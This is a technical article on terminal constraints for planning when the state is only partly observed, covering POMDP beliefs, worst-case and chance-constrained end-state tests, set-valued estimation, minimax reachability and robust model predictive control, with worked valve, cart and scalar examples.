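# Belief-state terminal constraints for planning under partial observability

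## Judging an end state that cannot be fully seen

A belief-state terminal constraint is a condition on the end of a plan for an agent that cannot see the full state of its surroundings. An ordinary terminal constraint requires the last state of the plan to lie in some safe set, and anyone who can see that state can check whether it does. An agent with a partial view has only a range of states that fit what it has observed, some perhaps more likely than others, so the condition has to apply to the range. The strict form requires every state in the range to be safe, while weaker forms tolerate a small probability of an unsafe one. Control theorists worked on the strict form from the late 1960s, and researchers in AI planning and robotics later developed their own versions. The same question now comes up for language-model agents.

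The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979, shows how operators can misjudge a state they cannot fully see. A relief valve on the cooling system opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, control room instruments indicated that the valve was closed, so the operators did not know that cooling water was escaping through it as steam. No instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core, and the operators inferred that it did from the water level in another vessel. They turned off the coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate, and cut back the emergency water. The core overheated and partly melted.

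### Beliefs and how they change

The standard model for such situations is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, trace it to work by Åström in 1965, and its wide use in artificial intelligence to Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. A POMDP has a set of actions and a set of states, each describing the surroundings in as much detail as the task needs. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of moving to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The agent receives an observation o rather than s′ itself. The probability of that observation, O(o | s′, a), depends on the state just reached and, in some versions, on the action. "Markov" means that the next state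 depends only on the present state and the action. Many definitions add a reward for each action, which matters for choosing among safe plans but does not affect whether an end state is safe.

An example with a single valve can be worked by hand. The valve is either closed, which is safe, or stuck open ("stuck"), which is unsafe. Before taking a reading, the agent assigns a probability of 0.1 to stuck. A sensor reads "closed" with probability 0.95 if the valve is closed and 0.10 if it is stuck, and otherwise it reads "open". For now, the only action is to take a reading, which does not change the valve's state. The figures are illustrative and unrelated to Three Mile Island.

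The agent's belief b is a probability distribution over the possible current states, given all past actions and observations. Here it starts as two numbers, 0.9 and 0.1. A belief may compress a long history into much less data, but Kaelbling and colleagues point out that it is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the agent has computed it properly, more detail about past actions or observations would add nothing about the current state. A test on the final belief therefore loses no useful information, as long as the model is right.

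After action a and observation o, the new belief follows from Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is the predicted probability of landing in s′, before the agent observes anything new. The factor in front weights this prediction by how likely the observation is in s′. The denominator is the total probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the updated probabilities add up to one.

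Suppose the sensor reads "closed". Taking a reading doesn't move the valve, so the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged. Multiplying each state's prior probability by the likelihood of the reading gives 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 for closed and 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.010 for stuck. The probability that the valve is stuck is then 0.010 / 0.865, or 1.16%. A second independent "closed" reading changes the two products to 0.81225 and 0.001, which lowers that probability to 0.12%. Each further independent "closed" reading divides the odds of a stuck valve by 9.5, but they never reach zero.

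This calculation assumes that the readings are independent. If one broken wire affects both, the second reading repeats the error of the first and the probability stays at 1.16%. The update formula cannot represent this link between readings because O depends only on the state and the action. A modeller who is worried about the wire has to include its condition in the state.

Often nobody knows the probabilities well enough to run this calculation, and a coarser one is available. The belief support B is the set of states with non-zero probability under the belief, which is to say every state consistent with the observations. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, update it with a rule that, in the notation used here, is

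B′ = { s′ : T(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and O(o | s′, a) > 0 }

This rule needs only a list of possible transitions and observations. LaValle (2020), in *Nondeterministic Information Spaces*, builds the same kind of set by taking the union of all states the action could lead to from any state in B, then intersecting it with the states in which the observation could have occurred. An action with uncertain effects can enlarge the set, but an observation cannot. In LaValle's small example, the states are 0, 1 and 2, and a sensor returns the state's number plus an unknown error of 0, 1 or 2. A reading of 2 excludes nothing, a reading of 3 excludes state 0, and a reading of 4 leaves only state 2.

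For the valve, the support starts as {closed, stuck}. A "closed" reading is possible in both states, so the support stays the same even after a thousand such readings.

A belief often changes while its support stays the same. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot moves along a row of four squares. The goal is the third square, and the robot is equally likely to start on any of the other three. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot west. After two moves east without seeing the goal, the robot is on the fourth square with probability 0.736 and on the first with probability 0.100. As long as the robot doesn't see the goal, none of the three squares drops to zero probability, because any of the moves may have failed.

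A fixed hidden fault, like the stuck valve, is easier to handle in one respect because the support never grows. Models with such a fault are what Fijalkow and colleagues call posterior-deterministic, meaning that the current state, action and observation together determine the next state. If two hidden states produce observations at different rates, an agent that can keep sampling those observations becomes arbitrarily confident about which state it is in. That may well be enough to satisfy a probability limit, but it does not remove the unlikely state from the support.

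### Three tests for the last step

Write U for the set of unsafe states, b for the belief at the last step of the plan and B for its support. An agent could then judge the end of its plan in any of these ways:

- The most likely state is safe: argmaxₛ b(s) ∉ U.
- The probability of an unsafe state is at most a stated limit δ: Σ b(s) over s ∈ U ≤ δ. This is a chance constraint.
- Every state in the support is safe: B ∩ U = ∅. This is the worst-case terminal constraint.

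For the valve they come out as follows.

| Readings before the end | Probability of stuck | Most likely state safe | At most 5% unsafe | At most 1% unsafe | Every possible state safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| "Closed" | 1.16% | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| "Closed" twice | 0.12% | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| "Closed", then "open" | 17.4% | pass | fail | fail | fail |
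| "Open" | 66.7% | fail | fail | fail | fail |

The most-likely-state test is by far the weakest of these. The valve passes it before anyone has looked, and again after two contradictory readings. Kaelbling and colleagues consider using the most probable state as the agent's whole summary of its situation, but reject this as "not sufficient in general" because a lost agent may need to stop and read a map before doing anything else. In larger models the test can be badly wrong. If one safe state has probability 0.3 and seven unsafe states have 0.1 each, the most likely state is safe, but the plan ends in an unsafe state seven times in ten. The test can also fail a fairly good plan. If one unsafe state has probability 0.04 and 32 safe states have 0.03 each, the most likely state is unsafe, even though the plan ends safely 96% of the time.

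A chance constraint avoids this by limiting the total probability of all the unsafe states. *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives* (Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki, 2018) uses two constraints of this kind. A belief counts as safe if the total probability of the unsafe states is below δ₂, and as having reached the goal if the total probability of the goal states is above 1 − δ₁. In the paper's example, a robot picking up a cup in a kitchen must end up holding it with probability above 0.8 while keeping the probability of a collision below 0.2. *Probabilistic Information Spaces* (LaValle, 2020) also allows a goal to be a constraint on probabilities, such as a probability above one half for a particular state.

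The model doesn't determine δ, so someone has to choose it according to how bad a leak would be. One "closed" reading is enough to meet a 5% limit but not a 1% limit. A planner may apply the limit once, at the start, or at every belief the plan can lead to. Whether a plan meets the limit also depends on the sensor's error rate. If the sensor read "closed" on a stuck valve half the time instead of one time in ten, a single "closed" reading would leave a 5.5% probability that the valve was stuck, which exceeds even the 5% limit. An agent that still assumed the one-in-ten rate would accept the plan under that limit when it should have refused it.

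The worst-case test needs none of these numbers. In *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) treat a belief as bad if its support contains even one state the agent must avoid, and as having reached the goal only if its support lies wholly inside the goal set. Two beliefs with the same support are therefore always judged the same way. This simplifies computation, because the valve has infinitely many possible beliefs but only three possible supports, {closed}, {stuck} and {closed, stuck}. The gain is limited in larger models, because a model with n states can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 supports, which is more than a million for twenty states.

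In a finite model, the worst-case test is equivalent to a chance constraint with δ set to zero. Evidence that makes a bad state less likely doesn't help a plan pass unless it rules that state out. A valve with a 0.12% chance of being stuck fails just as a valve with a 66.7% chance does, so an agent using this test will reject many plans that would have ended safely, a loss called conservatism. Conservatism is easiest to justify when the probabilities are doubtful. For example, a broken indicator would produce a run of reassuring readings, and an agent whose sensor probabilities leave out that fault will grow steadily more confident as the readings come in. Conservatism is much harder to justify when the probabilities come from long experience with many valves of the same type.

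### Two ways to pass the worst-case test

An observation that is impossible when the valve is stuck can make the plan pass, but more readings from the same sensor never will. Suppose the valve has a contact switch that only a fully seated valve can press, so that O(contact | stuck) = 0. When the switch makes contact, the stuck state is removed from the belief's support, which leaves {closed}, and the plan passes.

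The switch does not have to be reliable in any other way. Even if it makes contact only 60% of the time when the valve is closed, contact still proves that the valve is closed. If there is no contact, the probability that the valve is stuck rises from the original 10% to 21.7%, and both states remain in the support. Fijalkow and colleagues call a state "observable" when the agent always receives, on reaching it, an observation that no other state produces. The worst-case test is less strict, since it requires only that the final observation be impossible in every unsafe state still in the support. Any number of safe states may remain possible.

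The worst-case result then depends on assuming that the switch never shows contact on a stuck valve. If the contacts can weld together, so that this happens one time in a million, the probability that the valve is stuck after a contact signal is about two in ten million. That would satisfy any limit an engineer is likely to set, but the plan fails the worst-case test again. The worst-case test doesn't use probabilities, but somebody still has to decide which events are possible. If the modeller leaves out welded contacts, the plan passes, and the guarantee holds only for plants where contacts do not weld.

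The other way to meet the constraint is to act. Suppose the same pipe has a second valve, which starts open and which the agent can shut. The state is now a pair, and cooling water escapes only if the first valve is stuck and the second is open, so U contains only (stuck, open). Before the agent acts, the support is {(closed, open), (stuck, open)}. Shutting the second valve changes it to {(closed, shut), (stuck, shut)}, and neither pair is in U. The first valve is still stuck with probability 10%, but the end state is safe either way.

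The zero probability matters here as well. If the second valve fails to shut 2% of the time, independently of the first, (stuck, open) stays in the support with a probability of 0.2%. The plan then meets the 1% limit but fails the worst-case requirement.

A good plan will often use both. While planning, the agent does not know what it will observe, so the worst-case constraint has to hold at the end of every branch that could occur. "Check the switch, then stop" fails because the switch may show no contact. "Check the switch, and if there is no contact, shut the second valve" satisfies the constraint on both branches, again assuming that the second valve always works. With the figures above, this plan leaves the second valve open 54% of the time, which is an advantage if shutting it interrupts something useful.

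A system that is safe at the last step may not stay safe afterwards, because someone may have to open the second valve again. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) observe in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that tracking the possible states covers a system's history but not its future.

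## Guaranteed arrival in a target set, 1968 to 1973

Most control theorists of the 1960s treated disturbances and measurement errors as random, with known probabilities. A few assumed much less. In *Recursive state estimation*, Schweppe (1968) took a system's inputs and observation errors to be unknown except for bounds on their size or energy. Under this "unknown but bounded" assumption, an engineer might specify that a gust can push an aircraft sideways by up to two metres, without specifying which pushes are likely. Schweppe had in mind tracking an evasive target. The assumption suits that problem well because a pilot trying to escape has no reason to pick manoeuvres from a distribution the tracker knows.

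The estimate that comes out is a set of states instead of a single best guess. It is the belief support of the previous section, except that the states are now points in a continuous space and nobody can list them. Suppose the state moves by x′ = Fx + Gw and the sensor then returns z = Hx′ + v. Here F, G and H are known matrices, w is a disturbance from a bounded set W, and v is a sensor error from a bounded set V. If S is the set of possible states before the move, the set afterwards is

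S′ = (FS + GW) ∩ { x : z − Hx ∈ V }

This is the same predict-then-intersect update as for belief supports, written for a linear system.

The set of possible states is much easier to write down than to compute, because its shape can get more complicated at every step. Schweppe's algorithm tracks an ellipsoid that always contains the true state, since a centre and one matrix describe an ellipsoid. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), who credit Hans Witsenhausen with the set-based approach to estimation, improved on this algorithm. The gains in their version don't depend on the readings, so an engineer can compute them in advance. They also showed that if the disturbances and errors share one total energy budget, the set is exactly an ellipsoid, and its centre follows the equations of the Kalman filter, the standard estimator for random noise. With a separate limit at each instant, which they considered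 the more important case in practice, an ellipsoid can only enclose the set.

An ellipsoid that encloses every state the system could be in is enough for a worst-case test, because if every point of the ellipsoid is safe, so are all those states. The test is somewhat conservative. The ellipsoid also contains states that the system cannot be in, and the test can fail because one of those is unsafe.

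### Working backwards from the target

Knowing where a system might be doesn't tell a controller how to bring it somewhere safe. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, solved that problem by starting at the end of the plan. Their system moves in N steps according to

xₖ₊₁ = fₖ(xₖ, uₖ) + gₖ(wₖ)

The controller chooses uₖ from a set Uₖ, the disturbance wₖ can take any value in a bounded set Wₖ, and the starting state can be anywhere in a set X₀. The final state must lie in a target set X_N for every possible sequence of disturbances. For now, the controller measures the state exactly before each choice.

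The method sets T_N = X_N and then alternates two operations, from the last step back to the first:

- **The effective target set** is Eₖ₊₁ = { y : y + gₖ(w) ∈ Tₖ₊₁ for every w in Wₖ }. These are the points to aim at, because no allowed disturbance can knock the state from one of them out of Tₖ₊₁.
- **The updated target set** is Tₖ = { x : fₖ(x, u) ∈ Eₖ₊₁ for some u in Uₖ }. From these states the controller has at least one control that hits the effective target.

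A controller can guarantee arrival if and only if X₀ lies inside T₀.

The "if" half follows by construction. From any state in Tₖ, some control reaches Eₖ₊₁, every disturbance then leaves the state in Tₖ₊₁, and the argument repeats until the state is in T_N. For the "only if" half, take a state outside Tₖ. Every available control misses Eₖ₊₁, so for each control some allowed disturbance puts the next state outside Tₖ₊₁. Repeating this argument shows that disturbances can leave the final state outside T_N, whatever controls are chosen. Bertsekas and Rhodes describe this as a game against Nature, an opponent who sees each control before picking the disturbance. The game expresses the condition "for every w" and doesn't assume that real disturbances are malicious.

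A guarantee about only the final state does not constrain the earlier states. Those states matter for a chemical process that must avoid a critical region, or a spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere, so the paper also treats a target tube, a sequence of sets X₁, …, X_N that the state must lie in at the corresponding times. The recursion needs one extra operation, in which the planner intersects each updated target set with the tube's set for that step and carries the result backwards.

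All of these sets can be computed before the system starts. For a linear system whose control and target sets are convex polyhedra, the computed sets are polyhedra too. For other shapes, Bertsekas and Rhodes judged exact calculation extremely difficult if not infeasible, and they again used ellipsoids, this time inside the true sets. Schweppe's ellipsoids enclosed the true sets because it is unsafe to leave out a possible state. Bertsekas and Rhodes were approximating sets of acceptable states, so the unsafe error was to include an unacceptable one.

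### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the next state is x + u + w, with control |u| ≤ 1, disturbance |w| ≤ 0.4 and target |x| ≤ 1. To guarantee arrival in the target, the controller must choose u so that |x + u| ≤ 0.6. It can do this when |x| ≤ 1.6, which is the updated set with one control left. With two controls left, it must make |x + u| ≤ 1.2, which it can do when |x| ≤ 2.2. Each further step adds 0.6 to the bound, the difference between the largest control and the largest disturbance.

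At x = 1.5 with one control left, any u between −1 and −0.9 guarantees arrival. At x = 1.7 the controller can aim no lower than 0.7, and a disturbance of +0.4 then carries the state to 1.1. The state would still arrive if the disturbance were zero or negative, but arrival is not guaranteed. If the state must also stay within a tube of |x| ≤ 1.2 throughout, the updated set shrinks from |x| ≤ 1.6 to |x| ≤ 1.2. One step further back, the controller aims at 0.8, which it could reach from 1.8, but the tube again limits the set to |x| ≤ 1.2.

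A guarantee of arrival can depend on whether the controller acts before or after seeing the disturbance. With a target of |x| ≤ 0.3, the effective set is empty because the disturbance alone can move the state by more than 0.3. A controller that acts first therefore cannot guarantee arrival from any starting state, but one that saw each disturbance before acting could guarantee it from |x| ≤ 0.9. Bertsekas and Rhodes use this difference to analyse pursuit games, in which some starting positions guarantee capture, some guarantee escape, and others guarantee neither.

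### What sensor error changes

Now suppose the controller sees the state only through a sensor that can be off by some bounded amount. Just before the last control, the possible states fill an interval with centre c and half-width h. A control shifts the whole interval without narrowing it, and the disturbance then adds 0.4 on each side. The result can fit inside the target only if

h ≤ 0.6 and |c| + h ≤ 1.6

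The second condition requires every possible state to lie in the updated set, as before, but the first is new. Suppose the possible states run from −1 to 1, all well inside the updated set. At 1, the controller has to push left by at least 0.4, and at −1, it has to push right by at least 0.4. No single push does both. A controller that doesn't know its state can therefore lack a move that is sure to win, even when there is a winning move from each possible state.

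Suppose the starting interval is |x| ≤ 2.2 and there are two controls, with a reading before each. If the sensor error is at most 0.5, the first reading cuts the interval's half-width to 0.5 or less. The controller can then shift the interval so that it stays inside |x| ≤ 1.6 even after the disturbance. The second reading cuts the half-width to 0.5 or less again. Both conditions then hold, so the plan passes from the same starting interval as with a perfect sensor.

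With an error bound of 0.7, it fails for every controller. Suppose each reading falls at the centre of the interval the controller expected. The possible states then extend 0.7 on either side of the centre after each reading, and 1.1 after the last control and disturbance, which is too wide for the target. Planning more steps doesn't help, because the disturbance widens the interval to 1.1 between readings and the next reading may only narrow it back to 0.7. Knowing the starting state more precisely can help. A starting interval centred on zero with a half-width of 0.2 passes even if both readings are ignored, because the half-width grows only to 0.6 before the last control and to 1 at the end.

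This exact answer depends on working with intervals on a line. For noisy measurements in general, Bertsekas and Rhodes give only a sufficient condition, and only for linear systems with convex sets. They use an estimator with a known error bound, shrink the target by that bound, and check whether a controller can bring the estimate into the smaller target. The controller knows the estimate exactly, so the earlier recursion applies to it, with the jump in the estimate at each new measurement as the disturbance.

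In the scalar example, the method can reject every plan, including the one that passed above. This happens when the error bound is 0.5 and the estimator adopts each reading as its guess. The guess must end within 0.5 of zero, but it can jump by up to 1.4 between steps, with 0.4 from the disturbance and 0.5 each from the old and new sensor errors. The method works better with an estimator that ignores the reading after the last control. The error bound then grows to 0.9 and the guess must end within 0.1 of zero, but the guess no longer jumps at that step. The method now accepts any guess within 1.1 of zero before the last control, which is the exact limit for h = 0.5.

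Bertsekas and Rhodes name two sources of the loss. Their ellipsoids are larger than the true sets of possible states, and their method lets the estimation error take any value in its set at every step, although real errors depend on what happened earlier. They write that an exact solution exists in principle but seems to involve all the difficulties of dual control, where an action affects both what the controller will learn and where the system goes. Kjellqvist and Rantzer (2024), in *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control*, trace dual control to Feldbaum's observation that the best controllers for uncertain nonlinear systems tend to experiment as well as regulate. The scalar example avoids this complication because its sensor is equally accurate everywhere, so moving never improves the measurements.

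### Planning on sets instead of histories

With an imperfect sensor, the best control may depend on every past reading and action. If each reading can take ten values, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences after twenty steps, and a planner that works directly on histories has to choose a control for each. In *Sufficiently informative functions and the minimax feedback control of uncertain dynamic systems*, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1973) replaced the full history with a sufficiently informative function, a summary that keeps everything the optimal controller needs. It serves the same purpose as a sufficient statistic does when the uncertainty is random. The optimal controller then splits into an estimator that computes the summary and an actuator that chooses the control from it.

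For a target-set problem, the set of possible states is such a summary. The future depends on the present state and later disturbances, and success depends only on where the system can end up. If two histories leave the same set of possible states, the same later controls therefore guarantee arrival after both. A planner can run the backward recursion on sets instead of states. At the end, it accepts every set that lies inside the target. One step earlier, it accepts a set if some control leads to an acceptable set for every reading that could follow. In the scalar example, the sets it accepts before the last control are the intervals that satisfy the two conditions on c and h.

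This result justifies using the worst-case terminal constraint during planning, and not only to test a finished plan. However, Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2022) note in *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* that the set of possible states is enough when the cost depends on the end of the plan or on the worst single step, but not when costs add up. Two histories might leave a vehicle with the same possible positions but different amounts of fuel spent, and a planner minimising the worst total must account for that difference. *On Robust Control of Partially Observed Uncertain Systems with Additive Costs* (2022), by the same authors, handles this by attaching to each possible state the largest cost that could have built up on the way to it.

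Even for a pure target problem, the gain may be mostly conceptual. Bertsekas and Rhodes themselves found that the split into estimator and actuator simplifies the computation only for a limited class of problems. A set of arbitrary shape may take infinitely many numbers to describe, whereas an interval takes two. Baras and Patel (1998) ran into the same difficulty in *Robust Control of Set-Valued Discrete-Time Dynamical Systems* when they converted a problem with noisy output into a fully observed one, because the new problem was infinite-dimensional. The problem is easier when each measurement leaves only a few candidate states. *Minimax dual control with finite-dimensional information state* (2023) treats a sensor that returns the magnitude of a state but not its sign, and finds that a finite summary is enough.

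### Safe for any number of steps, but not forever

The results so far cover only N steps. In 1972 Bertsekas asked when a controller can keep a system inside a region X forever, again assuming that it sees the state exactly. Let R(X) be the set of states in X from which some control keeps the next state in X whatever the disturbance. Applying R n times gives Rⁿ(X), the states from which the controller can guarantee staying in X for n more steps. If R(X) = X, X is called an invariant set. Every state in X then has a control that keeps the next state in X, so checking a single step is enough to show that the controller can keep the system there forever.

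In the scalar example, the target |x| ≤ 1 is invariant because a push of 0.4 is enough to bring any state in it back to the effective set. If the dynamics are changed to x′ = 2x + u + w, the state moves away from zero without control, and the target is no longer invariant. The controller can guarantee one more step in the target from |x| ≤ 0.8, two from |x| ≤ 0.7, three from |x| ≤ 0.65, and in general n from |x| ≤ 0.6 + 0.4/2ⁿ. It can keep the state in the target forever only from |x| ≤ 0.6. A plan that ends at 0.9 satisfies the terminal constraint, but a disturbance can force the state out of the target one step later. At 0.601 the controller can guarantee eight more steps but not nine, so a check eight steps ahead would not reveal the problem.

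Here the finite checks at least converge on the right answer, but Bertsekas showed that they do not always do so. A simplified version of his counterexample has no disturbance, and its region is the interval from 0 to 2. If the state is below 1, the controller picks a number u between 0 and 1, and the next state is 1 + u. If the state is above 1, the controller has no influence, and the distance from 1 doubles at every step. If the state is exactly 1, the system jumps out of the region.

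Starting at 0, the controller can keep the state in the region for any finite number of steps, but not forever. Choosing u = 1/512 keeps it there for ten steps, and a much smaller u keeps it there for a hundred. However, with any positive u, repeated doubling eventually takes the state past 2, and u = 0 sends it to 1, after which it leaves the region.

The problem arises because smaller values of u work for longer, but their limit, u = 0, fails almost at once. Bertsekas's condition excludes such cases. Each round of the recursion has a set of state-control pairs that keep the next state inside the region left by the previous round. If these sets are non-empty and compact (in ordinary Euclidean space, closed and bounded) from some round onwards, then the states that pass every finite check are exactly the states that are safe forever, and the sets Rⁿ(X) shrink towards them. As long as the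 sets of pairs stay non-empty, the condition holds for continuous dynamics with an additive disturbance and fixed, compact sets of states and controls. It also holds for finite models, where the recursion stops changing after finitely many rounds.

Most engineering models will satisfy some version of this condition, so the jump at 1 matters more in theory than in practice. The runaway system is a more practical concern, because its dynamics are well behaved and a check made only at the horizon would not detect the danger. Ending the plan in an invariant set removes this problem, whereas a longer horizon only delays it. Designers of predictive controllers later built their end conditions around such sets. Bertsekas proved that ellipsoidal invariant sets exist for linear systems that a linear feedback law can stabilise, provided the controls are allowed to be large enough.

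With an imperfect sensor, the planner must check whether the sets of possible states can stay acceptable, which depends on future readings as well as future controls. Suppose the sensor in the original scalar system has an error of at most 0.5. After each reading, the controller can centre the possible states on zero, and the disturbance then spreads them to at most 0.9 on either side. Repeating this keeps the state within |x| ≤ 1 forever. If a single reading is missing, the half-width can grow to 1.3 at the next step, and the controller can no longer guarantee that the state stays within that limit.

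## Terminal sets in predictive control, 1990s to 2025

In model predictive control (MPC), the controller uses a model at each step to choose the best sequence of actions over a short horizon, carries out only the first action, and then plans again from wherever the system ends up. Bemporad and Morari surveyed work on robust versions in 1999. In *Robust Output Feedback MPC with Reduced Conservatism under Ellipsoidal Uncertainty*, Ji, Geng and Driggs-Campbell (2022) attribute MPC's popularity largely to its ability to handle many variables at once and to respect limits on states and inputs.

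A short horizon keeps the computation manageable, but the planner ignores everything beyond it. Suppose a cart starts at rest 20 metres from a wall. At each step it keeps its speed or changes it by 1 metre per step, then moves at the new speed. The planner looks two steps ahead and covers as much ground as it can without hitting the wall in those two steps. The cart speeds up to 1, 2, 3 and then 4, which leaves it 10 metres from the wall. The best plan is now to travel 5 metres and then 5 more, ending exactly at the wall, which is allowed. But after the first of those steps, the cart is 5 metres away at speed 5. Even if it brakes as hard as it can, it travels 4 metres and then 3, so every plan hits the wall.

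A terminal constraint prevents this. The cart needs v(v − 1)/2 metres to stop from speed v. If every plan has to end with at least that much room, the cart at 10 metres travels 4 metres, then 3, and eventually comes to rest at the wall. The combinations of distance and speed that leave enough room form an invariant set, because a cart that has room to stop still has it after a step of braking.

### Why the next plan always exists

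A controller is recursively feasible if having an acceptable plan now guarantees that it will have one at every later step. The usual proof builds the next plan from the current one. Suppose the current plan passes through states x₁, …, x_N, with x_N in an invariant terminal set. After carrying out the first action, the controller can keep the remaining actions and add one from a terminal controller, a fixed rule that keeps the system inside the terminal set.

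- The remaining old actions lead through x₂, …, x_N, and the planner has already checked these states.
- Since x_N is in the terminal set, the terminal controller has a permitted action there.
- That action leads to another state in the terminal set, so the new plan also ends where it should.

The same argument applies at every later step. For the cart, the plan "4, then 3" becomes "3, then brake to 2". The planner may well find something better, but it can always fall back on this shifted plan. The software for *Robust output feedback model predictive control using online estimation bounds* (Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer, 2021) stops the solver after 1,000 iterations. If the solver's answer is worse than the shifted plan guarantees, the controller uses the shifted plan.

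The proof requires an acceptable initial plan, so it does not apply to a cart that starts 5 metres from the wall at speed 5. It also assumes that the system arrives at x₁. A disturbance can move it to a different state, from which the old actions no longer work.

Some designers replace hard limits with penalties so that the planner always returns a plan, though the plan may break the limits. In *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback*, Leeman, Köhler and Zeilinger (2025) compared such a "soft-constrained" planner with their own robust one on a simulated rocket landing. The soft-constrained planner broke safety limits by a wide margin and made the rocket oscillate, while the robust one stayed within the limits.

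### Steering an estimate

If the cart's speedometer can be off by 1, a reading of 4 may mean the cart is doing 5 and needs 10 metres to stop instead of 6. A planner that works from the reading has to leave an extra 4 metres. Control theorists call this constraint tightening, and they use the term output feedback for control from incomplete or noisy measurements.

The standard construction for a linear system x′ = Ax + Bu + w uses three versions of the state. The planner works with a nominal state x̄, which follows the model with no disturbances. An estimator supplies x̂, its best guess from the sensors. The true state x is unknown. The controller applies the planned input ū plus a correction that pulls the estimate towards the plan:

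u = ū + K(x̂ − x̄)

Here K is a fixed matrix. Write e = x − x̂ for the estimation error and s = x − x̄ for the distance between the true state and the plan. Then

s′ = (A + BK)s + w − BKe

If K makes A + BK shrink errors over time, and w and e are bounded, then s stays in a bounded set around the plan, known as a tube. For limits of the form Fx + Gu ≤ f, the plan has to satisfy

Fx̄ + Gū + (F + GK)s − GKe ≤ f

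for every s and e within their bounds. The planner tightens the terminal set in the same way. The result is a worst-case terminal constraint, because the real system respects its limits in every state that the error bounds allow.

The margins can use up most of the available control. In the scalar system of the previous section, x′ = x + u + w, the control can push by at most 1, the disturbance by at most 0.4, and the sensor error is at most 0.5. If the latest reading serves as the estimate and K = −0.5, the true state can stray up to 1.3 from the plan, and the corrections can need a push of up to 0.9. That leaves the plan a push of at most 0.1, and if the state has to stay within |x| ≤ 3, the plan has to stay within |x̄| ≤ 1.7. If the terminal controller uses the same gain, the terminal set is |x̄| ≤ 0.2, so a ten-step planner can start only from |x̄| ≤ 1.2.

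A stronger correction, K = −1, reduces the deviation to 0.9 but can require a push of 1.4, which exceeds the controller's limit, so no plan passes. Yet the exact set calculation kept this same system within 0.9 forever, because it combined each reading with what was already known about the state. If the state is known to be at most 0.9 and the sensor reads 1.4, the state must be exactly 0.9, so a push of 0.9 is enough. The linear rule uses only the reading, so it would require a push of 1.4.

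### The 2022 theorem and what it recovers

Ji and colleagues start from the ellipsoidal estimator that Bertsekas and Rhodes published in 1971. They assume a known linear system that is controllable (inputs can steer it to any state) and observable (past inputs and outputs determine its state). The disturbances, the sensor errors and the initial estimation error each lie in a known ellipsoid. They also assume that suitable terminal sets exist. From any nominal state in one of these sets, the feedback u = Kx must respect the tightened limits, lead into the terminal set for the next step, and lower a terminal cost by at least the running cost of that step.

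Under these assumptions, if the first planning problem has a solution, so does every later one. The true state and input stay within their limits at every step for all permitted disturbances and sensor errors. The nominal state converges exponentially to the origin, and the true state converges to a bounded set around it. The condition on the terminal cost ensures convergence because it makes the shifted plan's total cost lower than the previous plan's.

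The estimator complicates the proof because the error ellipsoid depends on readings that have not yet arrived. A reading that differs from its prediction rules out more states and shrinks the ellipsoid, but the planner cannot assume it will get one. Ji and colleagues therefore derive an error forecast that holds for all possible readings, and show that the forecast made at the next step is never larger than the current one. The new margins are then no larger than the old ones, so the shifted plan still satisfies them.

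Their main experiment measures how much room the margins leave. An older method, by Mayne and colleagues, splits the gap between the true state and the plan into two errors and bounds each separately. A sensor error pushes these two in opposite directions and cancels out of their sum, so adding the two worst cases guards against something that cannot happen. Kögel and Findeisen improved on this by bounding the two errors together. Ji and colleagues work directly with the total gap, and they also avoid enclosing the ellipsoids in boxes. Their test system has two states and an input limited to ±3, with disturbances and sensor errors of up to 0.25. In the long run, the methods need these margins:

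| Method | First state | Second state | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate error sets | 3.352 | 4.500 | 3.884 |
| One joint error set | 1.712 | 2.294 | 3.447 |
| Ji and colleagues | 1.174 | 1.443 | 1.963 |

Both older methods reserve more input than the system has, so neither provides a guarantee here. The new method leaves the planner about 1.04 of the 3 units of input. With smaller disturbances, the joint-set method also works, but the new controller runs closer to the limits and settles faster.

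The test suits the new method, because the simulated noise is bounded by a disc and the older methods had to enclose that disc in a square. Ji and colleagues also tuned their own estimator with a grid search but took the older methods' estimator gain from an earlier paper, so tuning may explain some of the difference. They justify using ellipsoids by showing that errors from an indoor positioning system and a satellite receiver fall in roughly elliptical clouds. This is decent evidence about the shape of the errors but weaker evidence for the hard bound that the theorem needs, since a larger error may not have occurred yet.

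They also simulated a quadrotor drone with twelve states, and it stayed within its limits. Its sensors measured every state with some noise, so the simulation tested how the method handles a larger system more than how it handles hidden information.

### Fixed and updated error bounds

The simplest way to bound the estimation error is to compute one worst-case set before the system starts and use it throughout. This set has to cover the errors that the worst disturbances in the model could cause, even if the real disturbances turn out to be mild. An online bound uses recent readings to rule out some of those errors.

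Recursive feasibility restricts how a bound computed online can change. If the bound could grow beyond its earlier forecast, the shifted plan might no longer have enough margin. The method of Köhler and colleagues, which also covers nonlinear systems, therefore requires a bound on the current error, a forecast of future bounds, and a limit on how far the estimate can depart from the model's prediction. Good measurements can then shrink the margins, which otherwise stay at their forecast values. The terminal condition applies to the nominal state and both error bounds, so whether a plan passes depends on how uncertain the state estimate will be at the end as well as on where the system will be.

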